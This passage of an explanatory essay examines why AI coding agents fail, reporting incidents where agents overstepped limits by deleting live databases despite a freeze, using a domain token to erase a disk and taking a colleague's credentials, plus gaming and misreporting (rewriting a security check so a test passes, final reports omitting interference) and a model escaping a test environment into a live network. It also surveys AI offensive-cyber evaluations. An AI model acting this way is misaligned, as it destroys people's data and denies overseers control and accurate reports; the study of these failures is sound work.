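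So the results conflict less than they seem to. A context file contains only what someone noticed, thought worth mentioning and managed to put into words. It would not have included the rules in the retrieval task, because the developers who followed them had no reason to think of them as rules. Jiang and colleagues also found that a specific lesson helped when it appeared as the agent reached the relevant code, while general summaries made almost no difference. The two studies' findings still differ on how often missing knowledge causes failure, but the tasks were different, and there is no reason to expect the same rate for all software.

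Written knowledge also goes out of date. Gholinejad found that in the median file that referred to locations in the project, between 9.5 and 22 percent of those references no longer pointed to anything, depending on how he counted. He was proposing a tool to deal with this problem. Also, an outdated reference does not necessarily make an instruction harmful.

Even when a task is well defined, it can be hard to tell whether an agent failed for lack of skill or lack of knowledge. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (Mehtiyev and Assunção, 2026) examined 19 agents' attempts at 500 problems from public Python projects. There were 55 problems that no agent solved. Twelve of those needed changes to at most ten lines in a single file, and human reviewers had expected each to take less than an hour. The best agent for each problem found the right file in all twelve cases and edited it in ten, but never fixed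 the problem.

One of these problems was in Matplotlib, a library for drawing charts. On high-resolution screens, Matplotlib doubles a figure's dots per inch and keeps the original value separately. When a user saved the figure, the program stored the doubled value, so the number doubled each time someone saved and reopened it, from 200 to 400 to 800. The correct three-line fix restored the original value before saving. Mehtiyev and Assunção attribute such failures to gaps in "architectural reasoning and domain knowledge". Here the necessary fact was in the code, but the agents had to see that saving a figure was connected with how it looked on a particular screen. The unsolved problems also had more tests than similar problems that every agent solved, so missing knowledge may not explain all of the difficulty.

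### What developers tell their agents

If Naur was right, people who know a program should be able to supply the missing knowledge when they see a mistake. *Sharp Tools* (Kumar, Bajpai and colleagues, 2025) observed this in 19 Microsoft developers, who used a coding agent on 33 open problems in projects they had already contributed to. The developers gave up on four of the problems for reasons unrelated to the agent, and were satisfied with the result in 16 of the other 29.

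The researchers classified every instruction the developers gave. They distinguished information available in the problem description or error messages from what they called expert knowledge, which came from earlier experience of the project. One developer, for example, told the agent that the team usually did not set an upper limit on the version of a piece of software. Such knowledge appeared in 49 percent of requests for a new change and 65 percent of requests to correct a change the agent had made. Among developers in managerial roles, the figures were 45 and 75 percent.

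People might do this because they find it easier to correct a draft than to explain everything in advance, or because they don't know that something needs explaining until they see the agent get it wrong. The study cannot distinguish between these reasons, but Kumar and colleagues also reported that it is difficult to know when and how to communicate tacit knowledge. One developer knew from experience that a test was taking so long because it was failing, but didn't tell the agent and started working on the problem by hand until the agent detected the failure itself.

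The agent in that study ran Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now very old, and most of the developers had never used such a tool before. But people who build coding agents were still describing the problem in 2026. In *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?*, Lyu, Williams and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 of them at 12 organisations between February and May, then surveyed 80 more. One interviewee said developers pass on some knowledge by word of mouth. When he did not understand why a piece of code was written a certain way, he asked the person who wrote it, but "the model has no way to ask". Interviewees also found that loading more of a project into the agent's context did not solve the problem and could hide what mattered.

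Part of this is a limitation of how people set up agents, since an agent could message a colleague. Some teams now have their agents stop and ask when they need knowledge they lack, and 83.5 percent of the survey's respondents rated this effective. Almost the same share approved of turning recurring pitfalls and conventions into reusable instructions. Lyu and colleagues collected opinions of these practices and did not measure how well they worked. Asking also works only if the agent notices that it should ask, and the agent in the retrieval task did not notice.

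Agents may also leave fewer people able to answer questions about the code. Interviewees described reviewing 10,000 or 20,000 lines where a week's work had once been a few hundred, and some had stopped trying to read it all. Lyu and colleagues use the term "comprehension debt" for code that a team accepts before anyone can explain or safely change it. In Naur's terms, such a program may never have been alive, because no programmer had a theory of it. One response is to keep the specifications and tests and have an agent write the program again when it needs to change. Naur recommended something similar for dead programs, but he expected the new programmers to build their own theory.

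### More code, and what became of it

If agents lack important knowledge of the projects they work on, they should help least where experienced developers know a lot that they have not written down. METR tested AI in such a setting in early 2025, when 16 experienced open-source developers completed 246 tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. METR decided at random whether they could use AI on each task. The developers took 19 percent longer with AI, although they had expected it to save them 24 percent of their time and still believed afterwards that it had saved 20 percent. METR listed their unwritten knowledge of the projects as one of several likely reasons for the slowdown.

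That result is now out of date. In February 2026 METR reported on a later round, in which developers from the original trial took about 18 percent less time with AI and newly recruited developers took about 4 percent less. Neither difference was statistically significant. METR thought these figures probably understated the benefit, because many developers had refused to take part or had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. The earlier slowdown therefore reflected the tools of the time at least as much as any lasting limit.

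*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026), by He, Agarwal and colleagues, reports larger gains among 802 developers at a company whose chief technology officer had told them to double their output with AI. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average number of pull requests (proposed changes to shared code) per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. Comparing developers with coworkers in the same month, He, Agarwal and colleagues cautiously attributed a 46 percent rise to adopting and continuing to use AI. The changes also became larger, and new features and bug fixes made up a greater share of them.

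The share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. It probably would have if agents had constantly been breaking unwritten rules in ways that people noticed. But developers chose the tasks, directed the agents and could correct them with the kind of knowledge that Kumar and colleagues observed. The result shows that people and agents together can produce far more code without a higher rate of obvious failure, but it does not show how much of the necessary judgment the agents supplied.

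He and colleagues also found a pattern that fits Naur's account. AI raised output by 44 percent in code repositories created since 2022, but by only 12 percent in older ones, an increase not statistically distinguishable from zero. The company had begun its core program in 2012, so there had been time for unwritten rules to accumulate and for the people who knew them to leave. But the newer repositories also used more modern technology, which may be easier for language models to work with, and the researchers could not separate the two explanations.

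Over the same period, the share of pull requests that at least one person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. Automated reviewers took over much of the work. They may be able to spot many kinds of bug, but people who know a project also notice when a change conflicts with something that nobody wrote down.

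In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits, or saved changes to code, by 40 percent. The cumulative increase was 140 percent with interactive agents and 180 percent with autonomous agents. But according to MIT Sloan, developers who used AI started only 50 percent more projects and put out 30 percent more releases. On four major app marketplaces, the researchers found a moderate increase in new apps and no increase in total use.

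Demirer and colleagues explain the gap by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25, which means that more of one is a poor replacement for the other. In the standard formula economists use, with equal weight on each, output is

Y = (½A⁻³ + ½H⁻³)^(−1/3),

where A is the contribution of AI and H is human effort, both starting at 1. If A rises to 2.8 and H stays the same, output rises by only 24 percent. Even with unlimited A it could rise by only 26 percent. The equal weights are only for illustration, but they show how a huge increase in coding can produce a small increase in finished software.

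Missing knowledge of a project is only one possible bottleneck. One person Lyu and colleagues interviewed said that writing code had never been the slow part, and that gathering requirements, dealing with other teams and deploying the software took longer. Some of that work requires finding out things nobody has written down, but some of it is waiting for approval or for a computer to finish. People also have limited time for apps, so the lack of any increase in app use may have nothing to do with the software's quality.

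None of these figures would reveal a mistake like the missing entry in the model directory, which caused wrong answers without an error message. Developers reverse a change only when they notice a problem, and they can do so only if an earlier version still exists. That is usually true of code, but not always of the data that a running program can delete.

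## Why do AI agents sometimes destroy live data?

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a database belonging to Jason Lemkin, who invests in software companies. According to *Cuando la IA borra tu base de datos*, he had spent nine days with the agent building a front end for a collection of business contacts, then told it to freeze the code. When he came back, the contacts were gone. According to the newsletter aiengsimplified, the lost data covered more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies.

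The agent later wrote that it had panicked in response to empty queries. If that is right, it queried the database, got no records, and treated this as a fault to repair, even though Lemkin had told it to leave things alone. An employee who got empty results during a freeze would have reported them without changing anything.

The agent also wrote that nobody could undo the deletion, but Fortune (2025) reported that Lemkin recovered the data himself. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. The company began separating development databases, which programmers use for testing, from the production databases that live services depend on. It also improved its system for restoring data and built a mode in which the agent only plans.

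### The old state file

Alexey Grigorev, the founder of the teaching site DataTalks.Club, gave a fuller account of his own loss in *How I Dropped Our Production Database*. On February 26, 2026, he was using Claude Code to move a small website to Amazon's cloud. He worked with Terraform, a program that creates and removes cloud servers and databases and lists everything it manages in a state file. Claude Code advised him to keep the new site separate from the platform that ran his courses, but he combined them to save perhaps 5 to 10 dollars a month.

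The state file was still on Grigorev's old computer. Without it, Terraform ran as if nothing existed and began creating duplicates. Grigorev noticed that the list of new items was far too long, stopped the process, and told the agent to delete only the duplicates. Meanwhile, he copied over his old Terraform files so that the agent could compare them with what it had created. The agent unpacked them and replaced the current state file with the old one, which listed the live course platform. When it could not finish deleting the duplicates individually, it proposed using Terraform's "destroy" command, which deletes everything listed in the state file, saying this would be cleaner and simpler.

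This reasoning would have been sound if the file had still listed only the duplicates. Grigorev also found it logical and let the command run. Anyone who worked at DataTalks.Club would have known that students were using the platform that week. The agent could have avoided the mistake without knowing this, by reading the list before deleting what was on it.

The command deleted two and a half years of homework and projects, along with the automatic backups. Amazon's support staff found a copy that Grigorev could not see and restored it about 24 hours later. Grigorev blamed himself. He now runs Terraform commands by hand, keeps backups that Terraform does not control, and tests every day that he can restore one.

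### A token for web domains

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software that car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. In April 2026 the coding tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system for testing. As Crane recounted in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*, the agent found mismatched credentials and tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume, or virtual disk, at the cloud company Railway. It looked for an access token and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to add and remove web domains, and did not know it could also be used to delete volumes. A single command erased the live database and the backups stored with it in nine seconds.

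The next day, a Saturday, drivers arrived to collect cars from rental firms that had no record of their bookings. Crane's newest usable backup was three months old, so he spent the day helping to reconstruct reservations from payment records, calendars and emails. An employee might not have known how much the token could do either, but would have known what the token was for and would hardly have thought of erasing a disk to fix mismatched credentials.

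Railway later recovered the data. Abdelwahab explained in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that the company's dashboard already held deletions for 48 hours so users could undo them, but the older interface the agent used carried them out immediately. Railway has since added the delay to the older interface. Crane had complained that every Railway token gave full access. According to Abdelwahab, narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made it obvious which one to choose.

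When Crane asked the agent why it had done this, it listed the rules it had broken, including one against guessing, and wrote that it had assumed the deletion would affect only staging. Crane called this a confession. The Daily WTF, a site about software failures, joked that the right prompt would also get the agent to confess to something it hadn't done. A language model's explanation of an earlier action is new text, and may not describe what led to the action.

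The three incidents involve four kinds of mistake, and PocketOS has all of them:

| Mistake | Where it appears |
|---|---|
| Taking a live system for a disposable one | The course platform in the old state file; the PocketOS volume |
| Treating an obstacle as something to remove | The mismatched credentials at PocketOS; probably the empty queries at Replit |
| Using a permission beyond its purpose | The PocketOS token for web domains |
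| Losing an earlier instruction | The freeze at Replit; the rules against guessing and destructive commands at PocketOS |

"Losing" an instruction could mean that it had dropped out of the text the model was working from, or that it was still there but had too little influence. A longer memory would help only if it had dropped out. Neither failure is clearly a case of missing background, because someone had stated the instruction.

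### The same mistakes in experiments

*ClashBench* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents deal with obstacles in 268 cases where a running task held something that a second task needed, such as a network port, a graphics card's memory or a meeting room. The agent had to do the second task and had enough privileges to stop the first, but nothing told it who owned the first task or whether it was allowed to interfere. Across 17 models, agents finished their own task and broke the existing one in 44.5 percent of runs. In one run, GPT-5.5 found that a live AI service was using the graphics card, shut the service down, and reported only that its own training job was running.

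The agents explicitly recognised the conflict in 64.7 percent of runs, and in 68.5 percent of those they deliberately interfered. They did not do what an employee would, which is to assume that a running program belongs to somebody and ask. The researchers then told agents, in one added sentence, that the computer was shared and asked them to avoid affecting existing work, but agents still broke the existing task in 38.2 percent of runs. In nearly a third of the successful takeovers that the researchers audited, the agent's final report mentioned neither the conflict nor what it had done about it.

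*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent, running Claude Sonnet 4.6, that was asked to make a failing test pass. A security check was blocking the test with the message "unauthorized", so the agent rewrote the check to let everyone through.

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how agents handle unclear instructions. It took 69 routine jobs, such as deleting old branches of code or rolling back a release, and worded each request in 32 ways, for a total of 2,208 prompts. The wordings combined four levels of clarity about the action, four about its target, and two levels of how much damage a mistake could do. A program compared the system before and after each run. In runs where agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or went further than necessary 55.8 to 67.8 percent of the time, depending on the agent and model. Most of the prompts were deliberately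 vague, so these figures do not measure how often agents go wrong in ordinary work.

Ji and colleagues also found that agents were almost as likely to act when the same job was described as being on a shared or production system, where a mistake would affect other people and could not be undone. We would expect this from a system with no sense of what matters. But the experiment did not test people, and engineers in a hurry may also pay too little attention to such cues.

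In *Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026), researchers gave 11 models 201 office tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and told every model to ask if a request was ambiguous. One request was to forward Alice's "Q3 Plan" email when there were two with that subject. On the ambiguous tasks, models changed something without asking 38.8 percent of the time. The rate was 10.6 percent when the item stood largely alone and 76.1 percent when it belonged to something like an email thread or a series of meetings. Human judges agreed that a question was necessary on only 10 of the 13 ambiguous tasks they reviewed.

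Even when requests were clear, agents made unauthorised changes in 4.1 percent of the runs that achieved what the user wanted. A checker that tests only for the requested result would pass those runs, so training with it could reinforce the unauthorised changes too.

Agents overstepped less in more natural settings. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) cut 100 real coding sessions partway through and had a language model continue them. The language model played the user and supplied the results of the agent's commands. In one scenario, the agent's own login failed while a colleague's valid credentials lay in a nearby file. Each of the three models tested used the colleague's credentials in 1 to 6 of the 100 sessions. Across all three scenarios, the models' average scores for overstepping ranged from 1.38 to 1.53 on a scale of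 1 to 10.

So agents probably don't often do what the PocketOS agent did with the token, but 1 in 100 is still a high rate for an action that can erase a company's records. Lim and Neo also tested a written rule against getting around file protections. With the rule in place, two of the models stopped getting around the protections entirely, but Moonshot's Kimi K3 continued.

### The wrong server at GitLab

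People also delete live databases, despite their experience of living in a body. On January 31, 2017, engineers at GitLab, a site for storing and sharing code, were trying to repair the standby copy of their main database. They emptied the standby's data directory to copy everything over again, but the copying hung. Late in the evening, one engineer suspected that leftover files were blocking it and tried to empty the directory again, but emptied the one on the main server by mistake. InfoQ (2017) reported that he noticed after a second or two and stopped the command, but only about 4.5 of 300 gigabytes remained.

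According to GitLab's *Postmortem of database outage of January 31* (2017), engineers looking for backups found that the daily backup had been failing because it used the wrong version of a program. The mail system had rejected the emails that reported the failures. The engineers restored the database from a copy that one of them had happened to make for a test about six hours earlier. Without it, they would have lost almost 24 hours of data. GitLab was down for around 18 hours and lost roughly 5,000 projects, 5,000 comments and 700 new user accounts. The company planned to show more clearly on screen which server an engineer was using, but put most of its effort into making recovery easier.

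Abdelwahab argues that a person knows "production" and "staging" mean different things, but an agent often does not. The GitLab engineer knew the difference between the main server and the standby, but he was wrong about which one he was using. Background knowledge does not prevent that kind of mistake, though it may have helped him afterwards, since he saw at once what he had done and the team asked colleagues for help. Abdelwahab thinks agents tend to keep going after a mistake. At PocketOS, though, stopping would not have helped, because a single command had already deleted everything.

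The comparison fits only some of the agents' mistakes. The GitLab engineer was wrong about the leftover files, but emptying the standby's directory was a normal part of the repair and would have done no harm on the standby. At PocketOS, nobody needed to delete any volume. An experienced person could easily have made the mistake at DataTalks.Club. Grigorev failed to catch it even though he teaches Terraform, according to Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* It is much harder to imagine a competent employee erasing a disk because some credentials did not match. Missing background therefore better explains why agents treat obstacles as things to remove than why they confuse two systems.

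The agents could have read the facts that would have stopped them. Lemkin's freeze was an instruction, the state file listed the live platform, and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume also deletes its backups. Someone could use this to argue that software is formal. But the reason to check these facts was that people depended on the data, and agents seem to give such reasons too little weight. If so, their poor judgment made them more dangerous in these cases.

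### Access and approval

Replit, Railway and Grigorev responded mainly by restricting access to live data or making that data easier to recover. Madden (2026), writing for a company that makes database tools, argues in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database* that such incidents are failures of tools, not agents.

Amazon took a similar view of an outage in December 2025. According to The Verge's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* (2026), unnamed employees told the *Financial Times* that Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, had chosen to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on. This caused a 13-hour outage in parts of mainland China of a service that shows customers their cloud costs. Amazon blamed misconfigured access controls and said that any developer tool, or a person working by hand, could have caused the same problem. It now requires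 peer review for production access.

Both accounts could be true. The access controls would explain why Kiro was able to delete the environment, but not why it tried. Weak controls best explain the size of the damage in these incidents. If Railway's 48-hour delay had applied to every deletion, PocketOS could have undone its loss within minutes.

Asking a person to approve each step offers less protection than it seems to. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's figure that Claude Code users approve 93 percent of permission requests. Grigorev read his agent's proposal to use the "destroy" command and did not stop it.

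### Whether newer models do better

If the main cause is ordinary unreliability, better models should make these mistakes less often. The results from *ClashBench* are mixed. The table compares successive models from the same developer, each running in the same agent software as its predecessor:

| Model | Deliberately interfered | Finished its task and broke the other |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 68.3% | 53.8% |
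| GPT-5.6 Sol | 58.7% | 45.9% |
| GLM-4.7 | 52.5% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 44.0% | 38.3% |
| GLM-5.3 | 56.6% | 47.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 66.7% | 49.0% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 62.3% | 50.8% |

OpenAI's newer model did better on both measures, but GLM-5.3 did worse than both of its predecessors. The last column can rise because a more capable model finishes more of its own tasks, but that cannot explain why GLM-5.3 also interfered more often than GLM-5.2. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest rates, deliberately interfering in 31.6 percent of runs and breaking the other task in 25.2 percent.

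Incidents have continued with newer models. Antipov (2026, *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*) reported in July that Claude Opus 5 had confused a live database with a test one, and that backups saved only part of the data. In October, an agent reportedly deleted the final cut of a whole season of a Swedish reality show (Landymore, 2026, *AI Agent Blamed for Deleting Entire Upcoming Season of TV Show*). These reports cannot show whether the risk per task is rising or falling, because nobody has counted how often agents work on live data without doing harm.

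In *Task Success Is Not Enough*, Gemini 3.1 Pro made unauthorised changes in 5.5 percent of runs and Qwen 3.5 Plus in 25.9 percent, although they completed similar shares of their tasks. Neither model has a body, so the difference must have another cause, most likely training. An instruction requiring confirmation reduced unauthorised changes by 52 to 71 percent in three models, but the share of tasks they completed fell by 13 to 17 percentage points.

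## Is breaking into a computer network like playing a game with fixed rules?

The agents that deleted live data did so by accident during ordinary work. Breaking into a network looks more like a game, and it should be formal if any computer task is. The state of the machines determines whether the agent has got in, and an attacker seldom cares about preserving other people's data, such as their bookings.

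Capture-the-flag challenges are the closest thing computer security has to chess problems. A designer builds a small system with a weakness and hides a string of characters, the flag, behind it. The contestant knows that there is a way in and that the puzzle contains everything needed to find it. A program can check the answer.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has used such puzzles since 2023. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a set of 70, including 18 for people with a technical background but little security experience and 8 for people with more than ten years of security experience. Before April 2025, no model could solve any expert-level puzzle. A year later, Claude Mythos Preview solved 73 percent of them, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*.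 Anthropic had released the model only to selected organisations because of its hacking ability.

AISI also estimates time horizons like METR's for security tasks, but at an 80 percent success rate. In November 2025 it estimated that they were doubling every 8 months, or growing nearly threefold a year. In February 2026 it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, or nearly sixfold growth a year. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then exceeded that trend. They solved almost all of the longest tasks, so the tasks could no longer measure how capable the models were.

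### Simulated networks

A real intrusion takes many steps across many machines, but a puzzle tests only one skill at a time. AISI therefore built cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks for testing attack or defence skills. In "The Last Ones", an agent starts by exploring a corporate network of about 20 computers and has to gain full control of it. The attack has 32 steps. AISI first estimated that a human expert would need 14 hours to complete it, then raised the estimate to 20. "Cooling Tower" is a 7-step attack on an industrial control system.

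*Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026. Models improved from one generation to the next, and they also got further when they could work for longer. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens, the short chunks of text that models read and write, improved results by up to 59 percent and required no extra skill from the person running the attack. The table adds AISI's first results for Mythos Preview on the corporate network.

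| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed, of 32 | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

A later version of Mythos Preview finished the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10. The industrial range went unfinished a little longer. The best models of February 2026 averaged fewer than one and a half of its seven steps. The first version of Mythos Preview never finished it, though it got stuck in the ordinary office part of the network, not the industrial part. The later version finished it in 3 of 10 attempts.

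AISI listed several reasons why these ranges are easier than real networks. Nobody was defending the ranges, and they lacked defensive software that companies often have. Agents faced no penalty for actions that would set off alarms. The designers had also planted the weaknesses on purpose and arranged them in a chain, so every range, like a puzzle, had a solution.

### A network with no planted way in

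AISI removed the last of these advantages in Zero Energy, a range it spent five months building with the security company SpecterOps. The range simulates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the network's security design, and nobody planted a route through it. The agents had to gain administrative control of the research division's computers, with no login credentials and no instructions beyond the goal.

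On December 1, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released in July, failed every time, while GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed and GPT-6.2 Astra in all 12. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) reported that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026), AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last much longer.

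The five hours in that headline were the length of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about 50 dollars. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that some reports compared those five hours with the five months spent building the range, although building a range is a different task from breaking into it. No human team attempted the range.

Besides applying known methods, the models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools, according to AISI, which had seen none of this in its earlier ranges. This matters for the relevance problem because nobody had listed the facts that would help a model get in, and an agent could have used up its whole budget on details of operating systems and network protocols that led nowhere. The Astra models reliably found the few that helped. A model that succeeded only 80 percent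 of the time would manage twelve successes in a row about once in fifteen tries.

A setup mistake helped the models by giving them more access to internal systems than AISI had planned, roughly as if an intruder already had a foothold. AISI had also switched off the models' safeguards against misuse, turned off one Windows security feature that didn't work well in the simulation, and left out updates from September onwards. But AISI calls the result "a floor, not a ceiling", because a larger budget or a person steering the agent could have improved it.

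Zero Energy is still a micro-world in Dreyfus's sense. Its designers made it self-contained, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the forgotten old equipment that real companies accumulate. A program could also check whether the agents had reached their goal. The agents never had to work out which of the company's research was worth stealing, and there was no right answer because the company was fictional.

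The result resembles the proofs that AI produced in the autumn of 2026. Someone else chose the goal, the environment determined whether the agent had reached it, and the agent was free to find its own route. For such work, the formal version of the digital reply looks right. An agent can find an unplanned way into a well-built network without a body or any knowledge of the people who might have used the network.

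Even a cyber range is less closed than a chess game, because an agent on a networked computer can sometimes leave the test. Martin (2026) notes in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* that models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. According to Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026), a model in July escaped its test environment and broke into another organisation's live network. Booz Allen, a consultancy that sells cyber services, presents this as evidence of capability, but it is also a case of an agent continuing its task after leaving the exercise. The difference between a simulated company and a real one was crucial to the people involved, but it may have had very little effect on which command the agent ran next.

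### When someone fights back

Zero Energy's machines ran software that watched for suspicious behaviour, but no security team read the warnings and responded. Tests there have not shown whether an agent could stay hidden, keep its access or do serious damage on a live network. AISI said in April that it would build ranges with active monitoring and real-time response.

*The Unfair Advantage in Cyber Defense*, from the robotics security company Alias Robotics, describes a similar experiment on simulated networks, in which an automated defender closed connections and changed the rules during the attack. The attackers' success rate fell to between 0 and 55 percent, depending on the network. The company uses these figures to promote its own software. Even if they are accurate, they may not carry over to a working organisation, because a defender in a simulation can close any connection without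 interrupting work such as paying salaries.

Dave Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, argued that AI will help attackers more than defenders, at least at first. An attacker gets a clear signal, because the attack either works or doesn't, and automated tools do well with signals like that. Defenders often can't tell whether an action has helped. They also have to act on the live systems they are protecting, where a badly chosen update can cut off every employee who works from home. Chismon quoted the security researcher Halvar Flake's maxim that offensive problems are technical and defensive problems are political, and concluded that a person has to weigh each defensive action and take responsibility for it.

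Chismon, who has a practical interest in the question, draws nearly the same line as Dreyfus does between the formal and the nonformal. If Chismon is right, an intruder can treat a network largely as a formal system, but defending the same network is nonformal work, because the defender has to know what the organisation does and which interruptions it can tolerate.

How well people defend a network varies a great deal. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency sent its own human testers against two organisations, and they got initial access to both. *Water sector passes, government sector fails* (Starks, 2026) reported that a water facility noticed and quickly isolated them. A government organisation also got security alerts but failed to act on them, so an attacker there would have faced conditions rather like those at Zero Energy.

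### Real networks

Over two weeks, AISI's engineers also tested several models on a staging copy of the cloud platform that AISI's researchers use. The copy contained no real data, but its configuration and detection systems matched the live platform's. The models started with an ordinary researcher's access and tried to reach things that a researcher should not see.

AISI's *Finding Cloud Misconfigurations with Frontier AI* describes a five-step attack that let one user reach other users' work and data. One model found it for under £150. AISI's engineers could follow the attack once they saw it, but thought routine review would probably have missed it. A basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the AI agents' activity, though a more advanced one flagged some.

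The engineers also asked a coding agent to read the platform's source code and report weaknesses. This approach took the least effort to set up and produced the most reports marked "high" or "critical". An engineer who knew the code then reviewed the reports and found that many of the problems were less serious than the model had rated them, or that an attacker could not have used them in practice. Some were compromises that AISI had made deliberately. Others would have been real weaknesses if another part of the code had not already dealt with them. Sorting the important reports from the rest required the most experienced engineers, and this approach used more human time than any other.

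These errors have different causes. When the model missed a protection elsewhere in the code, it overlooked something it could have read, which Shaw would call a failure to find implicit context. Often only the engineers know that a weakness was a deliberate compromise. How serious a flaw is depends partly on what the platform is for and what would happen if someone broke in. The agents that probed the running system had less of this trouble, because an attack that reached forbidden data showed that the flaw was at least serious enough to expose it.

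*Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (2025) is the most direct comparison with people. Ten professionals and several AI agents looked for weaknesses in a live university network of about 8,000 computers. ARTEMIS, the researchers' system for directing a group of agents and sorting their findings, came second overall, ahead of nine of the ten professionals. Agents built on existing software mostly did worse than the professionals. ARTEMIS reported nine valid flaws, and 82 percent of its reports were valid. One version of it cost about $18 an hour to run, compared with about $60 for a professional.

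ARTEMIS was good at searching a large network systematically and following many leads at once. It raised more false alarms than the professionals did, and it struggled with programs operated by looking at a screen and clicking. In one kind of false alarm, it reported that it had logged in when the system had only sent it back to the login page. It could have avoided this mistake without a body by reading more carefully, because the page's contents were available to it. The mistake therefore doesn't support Dreyfus, even though the agent was interpreting a code and a person looking at the screen would have seen the problem at once.

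The university's IT staff knew about the test and approved actions that they would normally have blocked, which favoured all the contestants. Participants had up to 10 hours of active work, while a professional test usually lasts one or two weeks. The sample was too small for firm statistical conclusions. The models are also a year old, which is a long time in this field.

### Finding flaws and knowing which ones matter

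Reviews of Mythos Preview show the same split between finding a weakness and judging it. The security company XBOW tested the model with a team of ten experts and called it a major advance. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that the model missed 42 percent fewer flaws than Claude Opus 4.6, and 55 percent fewer when it could read the source code. XBOW rated it good or excellent at detecting flaws, but lower on tasks that called for judgment. It was "mediocre" at deciding which commands were safe to run, which XBOW summed up as "Technically right, practically wrong", and "fair" at working out what threats a system faced.

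XBOW also found that losing access to the running system reduced the model's performance more than losing access to the source code, even when the flaw was entirely in the code. Many weaknesses arise only from how people other than the program's authors have configured a system or combined its parts.

In June 2026, Epoch AI reached a somewhat different conclusion from XBOW's in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* Based on public evidence, Epoch AI concluded that Mythos was a real advance in exploiting flaws, about seven months ahead of the earlier trend. It was less sure that Mythos was much more useful in practice for finding flaws. XBOW measured detection on its own tests, so both reviews could be right.

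Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that this newer model found and exploited several zero-days, flaws unknown to the software's makers, in widely used programs and mobile devices. GPT-5.6 Sol had not found them. Although the targets were real products, a computer could still determine whether an attack worked, as it could for the agent that attacked lean-zip.

More than 100,000 security flaws had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025, and the security company VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI (Clubic, *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025*). Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, said that the Linux kernel project alone had patched more than a thousand in a month (Martin, *UK faces 'unprecedented rise' in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, 2026).

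Attackers exploit very few of the software flaws that are discovered. The share known to VulnCheck to have been exploited has stayed near 1.4 percent, but because the total has doubled, the number known to be exploited has doubled too, to about 1,400. Some 98 or 99 of every hundred discoveries have so far made no known difference to anyone's security. Which flaws will matter depends on facts that aren't in the code: who runs the software, what it protects, and whether there is an easier way to get the same money.

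Fixing flaws depends on people too. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) reported VulnCheck's critical review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI had found. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers, so about 4 percent had been fixed. Some of the reports were no doubt recent, and a maintainer may have good reasons for leaving a minor flaw alone. Still, someone has to read each report and decide whether the flaw is worth fixing, and AISI's experience with its own platform suggests that the report's severity rating may not help much with that decision.

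### Knowing what to steal

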